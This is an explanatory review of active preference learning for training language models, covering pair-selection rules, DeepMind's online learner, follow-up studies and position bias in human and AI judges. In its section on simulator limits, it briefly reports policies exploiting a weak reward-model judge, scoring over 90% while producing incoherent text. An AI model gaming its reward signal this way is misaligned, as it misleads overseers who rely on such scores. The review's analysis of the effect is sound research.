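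An ensemble can also be overconfident because, as Hahami and colleagues note, its members can share the same failures. When all ten networks take their input from the activations of the same frozen language model, none of them can detect a proof error that leaves no trace in those activations. They then all give a similar wrong score, and a rule that selects pairs by disagreement skips the pair.

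### Two rules that use an ensemble

*Infomax* looks for the pair with the most disputed outcome:

1. Sample N candidates for the prompt.
2. Score every candidate with every reward model in the ensemble.
3. For each pair, convert each model's score difference into a predicted choice, and calculate the variance of these predictions.
4. Show the pair with the largest variance.

*Double Thompson sampling* looks for two candidates that might each be the best:

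1. Sample N candidates for the prompt.
2. Draw one reward model at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
3. Keep drawing reward models until one of them scores a different candidate highest, and take that candidate too.
4. If 30 draws all give the same candidate, take a random one as the second.

Both rules need only one score per candidate from each small network, and the large language model runs once per candidate. But they can choose very different pairs. Suppose an ensemble gives four candidates these scores:

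| Reward model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Infomax shows C and D, because the predictions for that pair have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for A and B. But all four models rate C and D well below A and B, so a user's choice between them won't help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling always shows A and B. Infomax also favors strange text, because an ensemble's predictions tend to vary most for responses unlike any that people have compared.

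Double Thompson sampling depends more heavily on the ensemble's scores being reliable at the top of the range. If every member wrongly scores a good response below A, that response appears only through the random fallback. As learning proceeds, the top two candidates may also become so alike that people can barely tell them apart.

### Entropy and reward margin

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed a selection rule for DPO that needs no ensemble. The rule first ranks a large batch of prompts by the *entropy* of the policy's responses, the average of −log π(y | x) over several samples, and keeps the highest-ranked prompts. It then generates a pair of responses for each one and keeps the pairs with the largest *margin*, the gap between the scores that DPO's log-ratios imply for the two responses.

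Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would satisfy it, even if the policy already writes the kind people like. Muldrew and colleagues also sum the log-probabilities over tokens, so a prompt with 400-token answers has about four times the entropy of one with 100-token answers if each token is equally uncertain.

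The argument for preferring large margins is that DPO takes its largest steps when a confident prediction is wrong, and a large margin means that the policy's implied scores predict the choice confidently. If the higher-scoring response has a predicted probability p of winning, the step has a weight of p when people reject that response and 1 − p when they pick it. When the predictions are accurate, the average weight is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a tie, 0.39 at a margin of one point and 0.035 at four points. When the predictions are no better than guesses, the average is 0.5 at every margin. By this measure, large margins beat ties only if people reject the higher-scoring response more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues expected wrong predictions to be common early in training. With models of about a billion parameters and GPT-4 making the choices, they found average win-rate gains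 of 1% to 6% over random selection.

### Optimal design

A statistician planning an experiment can ask which measurements would pin down an unknown quantity best, before making any of them. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply this to questions that each consist of a prompt and its responses. They represent each response by d known features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The design is a set of frequencies π(i), one for each question i, that maximises

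log det V, where V = sum of π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ

The columns of Aᵢ are the differences between the feature vectors of question i's responses. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that these frequencies also minimise the largest uncertainty about any question, and that at most d(d + 1)/2 questions need a frequency above zero. With d = 10 features, the limit is 55 questions, however many prompts there are. The calculation doesn't use people's answers, so developers can do it once, in advance.

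Suppose 999 questions compare the same two kinds of response and one question involves a third kind. Uniform sampling picks the unusual question one time in a thousand, while the optimal design picks it half the time. This is a large gain if the third kind is useful, but if it is garbled text, half the raters' work goes on text that no good policy would produce. M-AUPO, the set-selection method described earlier, uses a related measure but updates it as choices come in.

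Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that optimal design accounts only for how wide the uncertainty is, not for where it lies. If response A leads B by between 1 and 5 points, we already know A is better, whereas a lead between −0.2 and 0.4 leaves the order open even though the range is narrower. Their rule divides the uncertainty about each pair by the estimated size of its lead, so it concentrates on near-ties.

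This suits their goal of ordering every pair correctly. It suits policy training less well, because confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. If the better response leads by one point, about 10 picks give a 95% chance that the majority favours it. If it leads by 0.1 points, the same chance takes about 1,100 picks, and a mistake does a tenth as much harm. But in a model with shared features, a choice between two very different responses of similar quality also gives the learner information about other pairs. This isn't true of near-copies, because their features hardly differ.

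### An early test with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared infomax and double Thompson sampling with two simpler rules. Passive exploration showed two ordinary samples from Gemini Nano. Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured high-scoring candidates, with some randomness. All the active rules chose from 100 candidates per prompt, in batches of 32 prompts. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated people's choices, sampling each one according to the Bradley-Terry model. It correctly predicted 75.5% of held-out human choices about helpfulness.

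Gemini Nano stayed fixed while the reward model learned. In the test, the reward model picked the best of 100 new samples, and that pick competed against a single ordinary sample. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching with about 3,000 choices what passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept refining the scores of responses that earlier choices had shown to be poor.

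One prompt shows how uncertainty estimates helped. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling both at some point ranked the two responses in the wrong order. Double Thompson sampling could recover because its ensemble's range of predictions still included the right order, while Boltzmann exploration settled on the worse response.

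Part of the tenfold saving comes from collecting choices among responses more like those used in the test. The test used the best of 100 samples, while passive exploration collected choices among average ones, so its data covered the tested responses poorly. Boltzmann exploration corrects this mismatch without estimating uncertainty, so comparing double Thompson sampling with Boltzmann exploration, rather than with passive exploration, better measures what the ensemble adds. The experiment does not show how selection works when the policy, and therefore the pool of candidates, improves from round to round, as in the 2026 system of Asghari and colleagues.

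### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO with candidates sampled from the current policy. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by the entropy-and-margin rule, using the same number of labels for each. The four policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each policy trained on 10,000 examples per setting, and the settings covered harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following.

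Models made all the choices. They ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver, to three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers ran each combination with three random seeds and measured the win rate against the starting policy. They also checked general ability on seven standard benchmarks. These are six of the 27 comparisons:

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
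|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

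Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, so the active rule had no consistent advantage. The results don't establish that random selection is better, because many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

The active rule's clearest benefit was for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random selection sometimes destroyed the policy's general ability. With Beaver as the judge, ability fell by 9.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 15.9, consistent with one collapsed run and two normal ones. In one Gemma-2B run with this judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. The active rule avoided such collapses on this task but not on instruction-following, where Llama-3.2-3B's general ability fell by an average of 9.4 points under the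 active rule with DeBERTa as the judge.

The active rule also took longer to run, with one cycle of selecting pairs, collecting labels and updating the policy taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The delay is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels, but it matters less with human raters. In a batch of 64 choices, the extra time averages under three seconds per choice, much less than a person needs to read two responses.

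Oh and colleagues suggest that samples from a well-pretrained policy are already informative, so choosing among them adds little. But they tested only one selection rule, which doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, so their result doesn't contradict the gains from double Thompson sampling.

A later study of the same rule found a similar result. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three policies of about 7 billion parameters, with the language model Kimi-K3 making the choices. The rule scored within 0.7 points of plain online DPO on all four of their tests.

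Their own method is based on the observation that a pair can look uncertain to the model even when the user's earlier choices already show which response they would prefer. A second model rates responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. From the user's past picks, the method infers which trade-offs between these qualities the user accepts. It drops any of eight candidates that loses to another under every accepted trade-off, then shows the two on which the trade-offs conflict most. This raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 to 1.7 points over online DPO. Neither dropping candidates nor choosing the pair this way gave a gain on its own on that benchmark. The judge also wrote the rating guidelines, which may have made its choices easier for the method to predict.

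### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rules and found large differences between them. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models generated candidate responses, an ensemble estimated their quality, and a rule chose two for a language model to judge. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model on the finished data sets.

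They added two rules for choosing responses that contrast in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* draws one reward model and takes the candidate it scores highest, then draws another and takes the candidate that one scores lowest. *DeltaUCB* takes the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages four benchmarks, and the reward model column is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

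| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the contrast rules produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as intended, but usually paired two strong ones, and DPO learned little from the small difference between them.

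The poor result for double Thompson sampling can be reconciled with the earlier experiment because the two tests favor different kinds of data. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 100 samples, which requires it to rank the top responses accurately. DPO has to learn which features separate good responses from bad ones, and these are clearer when the two responses in a pair differ greatly in quality. The training method also matters. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling and random selection did much better when DPO was replaced with either of two other training methods, provided that the data set was large.

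The entropy-and-margin rule also selects pairs with large gaps, yet it brought no reliable gain in online training. One likely reason is that samples from a single policy are often close in quality, while responses from thirty models of very different sizes vary widely. Another is that the margin in DPO comes from the policy being trained, whereas Melikidze and colleagues estimate quality with a separate ensemble. Their results are good evidence for choosing contrasting responses when building a data set from many models, but they don't show how the same rules would perform with on-policy candidates.

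### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Melikidze and colleagues collect one comparison for every prompt and leave prompt selection to future work. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses prompts and response pairs together. In each round it samples three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and selects 50 of them for labelling.

Their rule selects pairs of responses based on how a choice between them would change the policy's weights. For each response, it calculates the gradient of the score that DPO implies, which is the direction of weight change that raises that score fastest. It then selects the pair whose difference in gradients is least like those of the pairs already selected. The rule updates this comparison after every selection, even within a batch, so it doesn't use all 50 labels on near-duplicates.

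Each gradient takes a lot of compute because it requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise a response's length would influence its chance of selection.

They tested the rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, for summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. A reward model trained on human choices supplied the labels and scored the final policies. The gradient rule generally gave the highest scores, although differences between rules tend to be smaller on larger models. The entropy-and-margin rule did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where it started well and then fell behind. This fits the argument that large margins help only while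 the policy's predictions are often wrong. A competing selection method based on a linear reward model was at a disadvantage because it kept using responses from the starting policy, while the other methods sampled new ones each round.

A separate experiment suggests that a good selection for one policy may not suit another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples and then trained both versions with DPO on each of three data sets. One data set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other.

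None of these experiments separates the benefit of choosing prompts from that of choosing pairs. Developers who train models on live users' choices can't choose the prompts, but they can use the same scores to decide when to show a second response.

### Whether people can answer the selected questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated choices, and a pair that is informative in theory can be hard for a person to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that rules based on the entropy of the predicted answer tend to select difficult questions, because this entropy is highest when people are likely to split evenly. Measures of information gain subtract the randomness of the answer, so they favour questions on which people have clear views that the learner can't yet predict, such as the disputed pair above. The survey also mentions unnatural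 questions, such as a choice between a very bad option and an irrelevant one.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active selection outside language models. Active selection often helped in its main experiments, which used simulated control tasks and artificial labels that always favoured the option with the higher reward. When the labels came from many crowd workers instead, no method did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the choices well.

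## A complete online learner and how much data it saved

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues combined on-policy candidates, a reward model updated after every batch, and an ensemble that decides which two candidates the rater sees. This learner needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that their offline method reached with 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, based on the shape of the two methods' curves.

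### The experiment

The policy starts as a 9-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) but before RLHF. The prompts come from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, maths, science and other topics. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt gets one choice, so a full run has 3,125 batches of 64.

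The simulated rater is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it samples each choice using Bradley-Terry probabilities. Because the rater is much larger than the policy, its preferences are more complex than the policy can likely represent. Asghari and colleagues argue that this makes the results more likely to hold for human raters.

In the evaluation, the trained policy and the starting policy each answer the 1,000 held-out prompts, always taking the most probable token. The same simulator then gives the probability that it would pick the trained policy's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. With 1,000 prompts, its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

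### How the two models change

After each batch, the reward model takes a step on the log loss described earlier:

change in reward model = sum over the 64 choices of ∇ log P(picked over other)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient of the quantity after it. The learner also shrinks any step longer than a set length, so one odd batch can't move the weights far.

The policy never learns from a pick directly. For two responses Y and Y′, the reward model supplies P(Y over Y′), and the policy's step for Y is

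(P(Y over Y′) − 1/2) × ∇ log π(Y | x) − β × ∇ KL(anchor, π)

If the reward model gives Y a 73% chance of winning, the first factor is 0.23 and Y becomes more probable. Each pair enters the calculation in both orders, so Y′ gets a factor of −0.23. The factor can't exceed 1/2, so an extremely high score for one response can't produce an enormous step. A lead of two points gives a factor of 0.38, and a lead of four gives 0.48.

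The second term pulls the policy towards an *anchor*, a moving average of the policy's own weights:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × new policy weights

Asghari and colleagues don't publish η. If it is 0.99 and the weights move steadily in one direction, the anchor trails them by 99 steps. A faster policy gets further ahead of its anchor and incurs a larger penalty, so the term limits how quickly the policy changes. A fixed reference policy would limit how far the policy ends up from the starting model, but this term doesn't. That suits a long run in which the best policy may be far away, but it removes a safeguard, because the anchor follows the policy even if it slowly drifts into bad text.

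The KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the standard objective, so the penalty is largest when the policy gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the anchor. The printed formula includes only the tokens that occur in Y, whereas a KL divergence sums over every possible next token. Minimizing the formula as printed would raise the probability of every sampled token, in both winning and losing responses, so it is probably shorthand for the full sum.

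### Collapse and the affirmative nudge

Without one further change, the online runs failed. The win rate rose for a number of batches and then dropped. Going back to a copy of the policy from before the drop, or taking smaller steps to delay it, gave a lower win rate than the final method. That method adds a small positive constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*, to the first factor:

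(P(Y over Y′) − 1/2 + ε) × ∇ log π(Y | x)

They don't publish the value of ε. If it were 0.05, the factors of 0.23 and −0.23 would become 0.28 and −0.18. For a near-tie, with P at 0.52, the factors would be 0.07 and 0.03, so the policy would become slightly more likely to give each response.

The paper offers no explanation of why this works, and at first sight the constant should have no effect. Averaged over the policy's own samples, an equal push on every response cancels out:

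sum over y of π(y | x) × ε ∇ log π(y | x) = ε × ∇ [sum over y of π(y | x)] = 0

The sum in brackets is always 1, so its gradient is zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this changes when the responses come from another distribution, because the constant pulls the policy towards that distribution. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), a constant shift in a related algorithm amounts to adding supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses. It also makes the policy less likely to move towards responses that its own reward model scores too highly.

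The DeepMind learner departs from pure on-policy sampling. It draws each token from the five most probable ones and trains mostly on the best and worst of sixteen candidates, which are not typical samples. The nudge may therefore work by keeping the policy close to text it already often produces. Nobody has tested this explanation on the learner itself.

The danger probably comes from the negative factors. They lower a response's probability, and the logarithm of that probability can fall without limit, whereas raising a probability has to stop at 1. The freed probability can go to any other text, including gibberish. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse in another reinforcement-learning algorithm to responses with negative signals. The warning sign was a token whose probability had fallen to a small fraction, such as one ten-thousandth, of its value at the time of sampling.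 Skipping the updates on those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, because later tokens in the same responses caused most of the damage.

A small nudge weakens the negative signals without removing them. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, guaranteed stability generally requires a nudge equal in size to the most negative signal. Here that would be 1/2, and the learner would then only imitate its samples, some more strongly than others. The smaller nudge prevented collapse in these runs, but it might not in longer ones.

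### How the ensemble picks the pair

The policy generates sixteen candidate responses per prompt, which form 120 pairs. The learner applies the infomax rule from the previous section and shows the rater the pair whose predicted choice has the largest variance across the ensemble.

The ensemble has 100 members, and each adds the outputs of two small networks to the scoring. The *prior network* keeps its random starting weights, while the *differential network* learns from the choices. Suppose the prior networks of two members score some kind of response at +1 and −1. If the rater has often compared that kind of response with others, the two differential networks learn to offset the difference, and the members agree. If the rater has never compared it, the two-point disagreement remains.

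By the formula from Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimate from 100 ensemble members has a typical error of 14%, compared with 47% from ten. The extra networks add less than 5% to the size of the model. They take their input from the main reward network, which keeps learning as choices come in and so can develop new features. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept theirs frozen. All 100 members still lack any information that the main network's features leave out. The ensemble affects only which pair the rater sees. The policy trains on a separate single estimate of the reward, with no bonus for uncertainty.

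In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The ensemble's variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." Only a choice from the second pair could teach the reward model anything about the right answer. The ensemble had not yet learned from any choices, so its disagreement reflected only how differently the underlying language model represented the responses.

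Infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment, where the language model stayed fixed. An improving policy produces fewer poor responses, which may be why infomax works better here. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison between the two rules, so double Thompson sampling might do as well or better in the new system.

### Dividing the gain among the parts

The paper compares four learners:

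| Learner | Source of the candidates | Pair the rater sees | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | Random samples |
| Periodic | Model refreshed every 25,600 choices | Two random samples | Random samples |
| Online | Model updated every 64 choices | Random two of sixteen | The pair shown, plus high- and low-scoring candidates |
| Information-directed | Model updated every 64 choices | Most disputed pair of sixteen | As for online |

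All three alternatives did much better than offline learning, and the information-directed learner did best. The published results show the win rates only as curves, so we can't divide the tenfold saving exactly.

The last two learners use the same schedule, number of candidates and policy update. The information-directed learner differs by choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement and by having a larger final stage in its reward model. The researchers found that the larger stage didn't help the other learners, so the gap between the two curves is good evidence that choosing pairs by disagreement helps.

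Unlike the offline learner, the online learner collects choices on fresh responses, trains its policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen candidates, uses a second set of 64 prompts per batch for which it collects no choices, and adds the nudge. Of these changes, Asghari and colleagues tested only the nudge separately. An offline learner could also use the extra prompts and the best-and-worst pairs, since both need only a reward model, so some of the gain may not come from online learning.

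Periodic learning can't help divide the gain at 20,000 choices into parts, because it is identical to offline learning until its first refresh, at 25,600 choices. Refreshing more often would help, but retraining from scratch each time soon takes a lot of compute. A run with seven refreshes processes 11,200 batches of choices in total, while refreshing after every batch of a 200,000-choice run would process nearly 4.9 million. The online learner therefore adjusts its existing models instead.

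The online learner saves choices without generating far more text. It samples sixteen responses to each of 128 prompts for every 64 choices, or about 640,000 responses for 20,000 choices. The offline learner samples two responses per prompt for the rater and two more to train the policy, or about 800,000 responses for 200,000 choices.

### Updating the policy without a reward model

The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, as online DPO does. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline learning but wasn't competitive with the online learner that used a reward model. They don't describe the methods they tried, so the result doesn't rule out a better method.

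Based on the numbers in a single batch, there may be two reasons for the difference. The first is that the online learner has more pairs to train on. From 64 choices, it builds 512 training pairs for the policy, counting each order separately. The rater has seen 128 of them, and the reward model supplies the signal for the other 384. A direct method has only the pairs that the rater judged.

The second reason is that raters' choices are noisy. If the rater picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, 40% of direct updates push the policy the wrong way. A reward model combines evidence from many similar choices, so once it has learned which kind of response is better, it can push the policy the right way even when the latest choice was wrong. This advantage disappears when the reward model is wrong, because it then repeats its error on hundreds of pairs that nobody checks.

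A reward model also lets the learner use different pairs for different purposes. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor DPO results of infomax pairs to a conflict between reducing uncertainty and producing good training data for the policy. The DeepMind learner largely avoids this conflict by asking the rater about disputed pairs and training the policy mainly on pairs with a large gap in score.

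### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the gain, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the offline and information-directed results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n choices, a is the number of choices at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline choices that n online choices replace:

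offline choices = a_off × (n/a_on)^(b_on/b_off)

If b is larger for the online learner, the saving grows with n. In the reported figures, online choices increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the matching number of offline choices increases 5,000-fold, from about 200,000 to a billion. These increases imply that b_on/b_off is about 2.2, so every tenfold increase in online choices would match a 150-fold increase in offline ones.

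The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices, a ratio of 1.8 would make it about 230-fold at a million choices, and a ratio of 2.5 would make it about 3,500-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection has to extend the offline curve to at least 5,000 times that many choices.

The formula also assumes that both learners approach a win rate of 100%, which can't be quite right. If the starting model already gives the best answer to the sentiment question, "Positive", training can't raise the win rate on that prompt above 50%. If a fifth of the prompts were like this, the overall win rate could never exceed 90%. As a learner approaches such a ceiling, extra choices raise its win rate by less than the fitted curve predicts. The two learners could also have different ceilings, and then the saving at a given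 win rate might stop growing or become meaningless. The thousandfold figure is best read as a sign that the curves were moving apart within the range measured.

### What the simulator leaves out

The tenfold saving is based on measured win rates, but the conditions favoured the learner. The simulated rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, while real people's choices don't. The simulator's only biases are those its own reward model learned from human data, and fatigue and changing preferences don't affect its choices.

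Careless answers should matter less than systematic bias. If people answered at random 10% of the time, each choice between two evenly matched responses would carry about 19% less information, so a learner would need 23% more choices. This would affect offline and online learners alike, so the ratio between the numbers of choices they need would stay roughly the same. But a learner that needs a tenth as many choices to pick up a preference also needs a tenth as many to pick up a bias.

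The simulator that trains the policy also judges it, so a flaw in its scoring would raise the measured win rate even if the responses got worse. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as both trainer and judge, and win rates often exceeded 90% while some policies became incoherent. When asked what naphthalene does, one policy replied with a remark about a rigged election. A rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro is much harder to exploit, and the sample answers in the DeepMind paper are coherent. In one, the information-directed policy solves a maths problem that the offline policy gets wrong because of an algebra slip. But the researchers picked these examples to be simple and extreme, and they report no evaluations by people or by a second judge.

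Asghari and colleagues also built the offline baseline themselves. They developed all four learners by trial and error, and a different team might have built a stronger offline method. Nobody outside Google can easily check this, because the prompts and the simulator are internal and the paper omits settings such as ε, β and η. They say they didn't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

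No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, finds the saving within the simulator convincing but doubts that the projected trend would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

### A later test with an outside judge

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up, and describes a different learner built on similar principles. The learner samples 20 candidates per prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. The learner sends the prompts with the most divided votes to the rater. The ensemble makes the choice for the rest, and the policy learns from both sets of choices with DPO. The ensemble trains only on the rater's choices, so that it doesn't learn from its own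 guesses.

A reward model played the rater, always picking the response with the higher score. For evaluation, Singhal and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2, which has a separate judge. The table shows final length-controlled win rates and the number of choices collected from the rater:

| Policy | Passive online DPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000 choices) | 15.3% (31,500) |
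| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO passed passive DPO's best score at a checkpoint with two to nine times fewer choices, depending on the policy. The passive learner was already online, so this saving comes on top of any gain from fresh responses. The figure is rough because most checkpoints come from single runs. When AERO sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random, its win rate under the training judge was lower at every budget, so directing the choices to disputed prompts helped.

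With Llama-3.2-1B, AERO consistently beat SEA, an earlier ensemble method, under the reward model that trained them both. The difference looked smaller under the outside judge, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 11.7% for AERO and 11.5% for SEA and standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 points. The DeepMind results could also shrink under a second judge, though a tenfold saving can shrink further than a narrow lead before it disappears.

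### Why active selection failed elsewhere

These gains seem to conflict with the finding of Oh and colleagues that random selection was hard to beat. The three systems differ in several ways:

| | DeepMind learner | AERO | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | Ensemble variance | Ensemble votes and variance | Policy entropy and DPO margin |
| Candidates per prompt | 16 | 20 | 2 |
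| Policy update | Through a reward model | DPO | DPO |
| Policy size (parameters) | 9 billion | 1 to 8 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Choices from the rater | Up to 200,000 | 18,300 to 31,500 | 10,000 |
| Result against passive or random selection | Better | Better | No consistent gain |

AERO also trains its policy with DPO, and its policies are about as small as those of Oh and colleagues, yet active selection still helped. This makes it less likely that direct updating or model size alone explains the negative result. However, AERO uses a reward model to label the remaining prompts, so it isn't a purely direct method.

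The basis for selection is a more plausible explanation. Ensemble disagreement approximates epistemic uncertainty, which entropy and margin don't measure. The number of responses per prompt probably matters too. With two responses, a selection rule can only choose which prompts to ask about, because there is only one pair to compare. The DeepMind learner asks about every prompt and chooses among 120 pairs of responses.

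Instability may also have hidden some of the benefit of selection. Oh and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, used each choice for four updates and had no equivalent of the nudge. Some of their runs collapsed, which made the averages vary so much between seeds that a moderate gain would have been hard to see. But instability can't explain the results with GPT-5 judges, because those runs were mostly stable and random selection still did better.

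No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A direct test would run the entropy-and-margin rule and the ensemble rule in the same learner, with the same sixteen candidates and the same number of choices.

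## Biases in users' choices and how repeated training amplifies them

Feedback bias is a systematic gap between what people pick and the quality that training should improve. Collecting more choices doesn't remove it, though it does average out noise, such as a tired or distracted user picking the worse of two responses today and the better one tomorrow.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is longer and users pick it 55% of the time. After 100 choices, the standard error is five percentage points, so this preference could easily be due to chance. After 10,000 choices, it is half a percentage point, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the reward model scores the longer response 0.2 points higher.

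### Three parts of a choice

An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula separates the influences on a choice between responses A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + d + c)))

Here q is the difference in quality, d is a display effect and c is a content effect. Positive values favour A. A display effect comes from how the interface presents the responses, such as which one appears first. A content effect comes from features of the text that people overvalue, such as length or agreement with the user. If A is worse by 0.3 points, but its position adds 0.2 and its length adds 0.4, users pick it 57% of the time.

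Developers can change the display without touching the text, which makes display effects much easier to correct.

### Position and random ordering

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 point, and appearing first adds 1 point to either response. Without the position effect, users would pick A 73% of the time. With it, they pick A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the system orders the responses at random, users pick A 69% of the time on average.

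A reward model that ignores position then estimates A's lead at 0.80 points instead of 1. The ranking is still correct, because A wins more often than B does from the same position. The smaller gap affects the policy about as much as raising β by a quarter would. But if the system always shows the newest policy's response first, the reward model counts the whole position effect as quality. The new policy would then win 62% of comparisons even if its responses were half a point worse.

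A system that records the order of the responses can recover the full lead. In the example, the log-odds of picking A are 2 in one order and 0 in the other. Half their sum is the quality difference, 1, and half their difference is the position effect, also 1. This assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair, which may not hold. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge favoured the second statement in one political science study but had almost no preference for either position in another.

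Position usually has a small effect on human raters' choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%, either because they had read it more recently or because stronger models had produced more of the second responses. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also reports a low position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a larger imbalance in 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. When ties are excluded, annotators preferred the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. This imbalance, too, could reflect which models supplied the A responses.

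AI judges, which stand in for people in many of the experiments above, can be much more sensitive to order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In 27 runs with AI judges in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided a median of 40% of the items. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this pulled the results towards 50%, as in the example.

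Position matters most when the responses are close in quality. With a position effect of 1, A's pick rate is 73% or 27%, depending on its position, if the responses are equally good, but 99% or 95% if A is four points better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes this pattern in GPT-4's judgements. Candidates from a single policy are often close in quality, so random ordering is more important for online learning than for comparing very different models.

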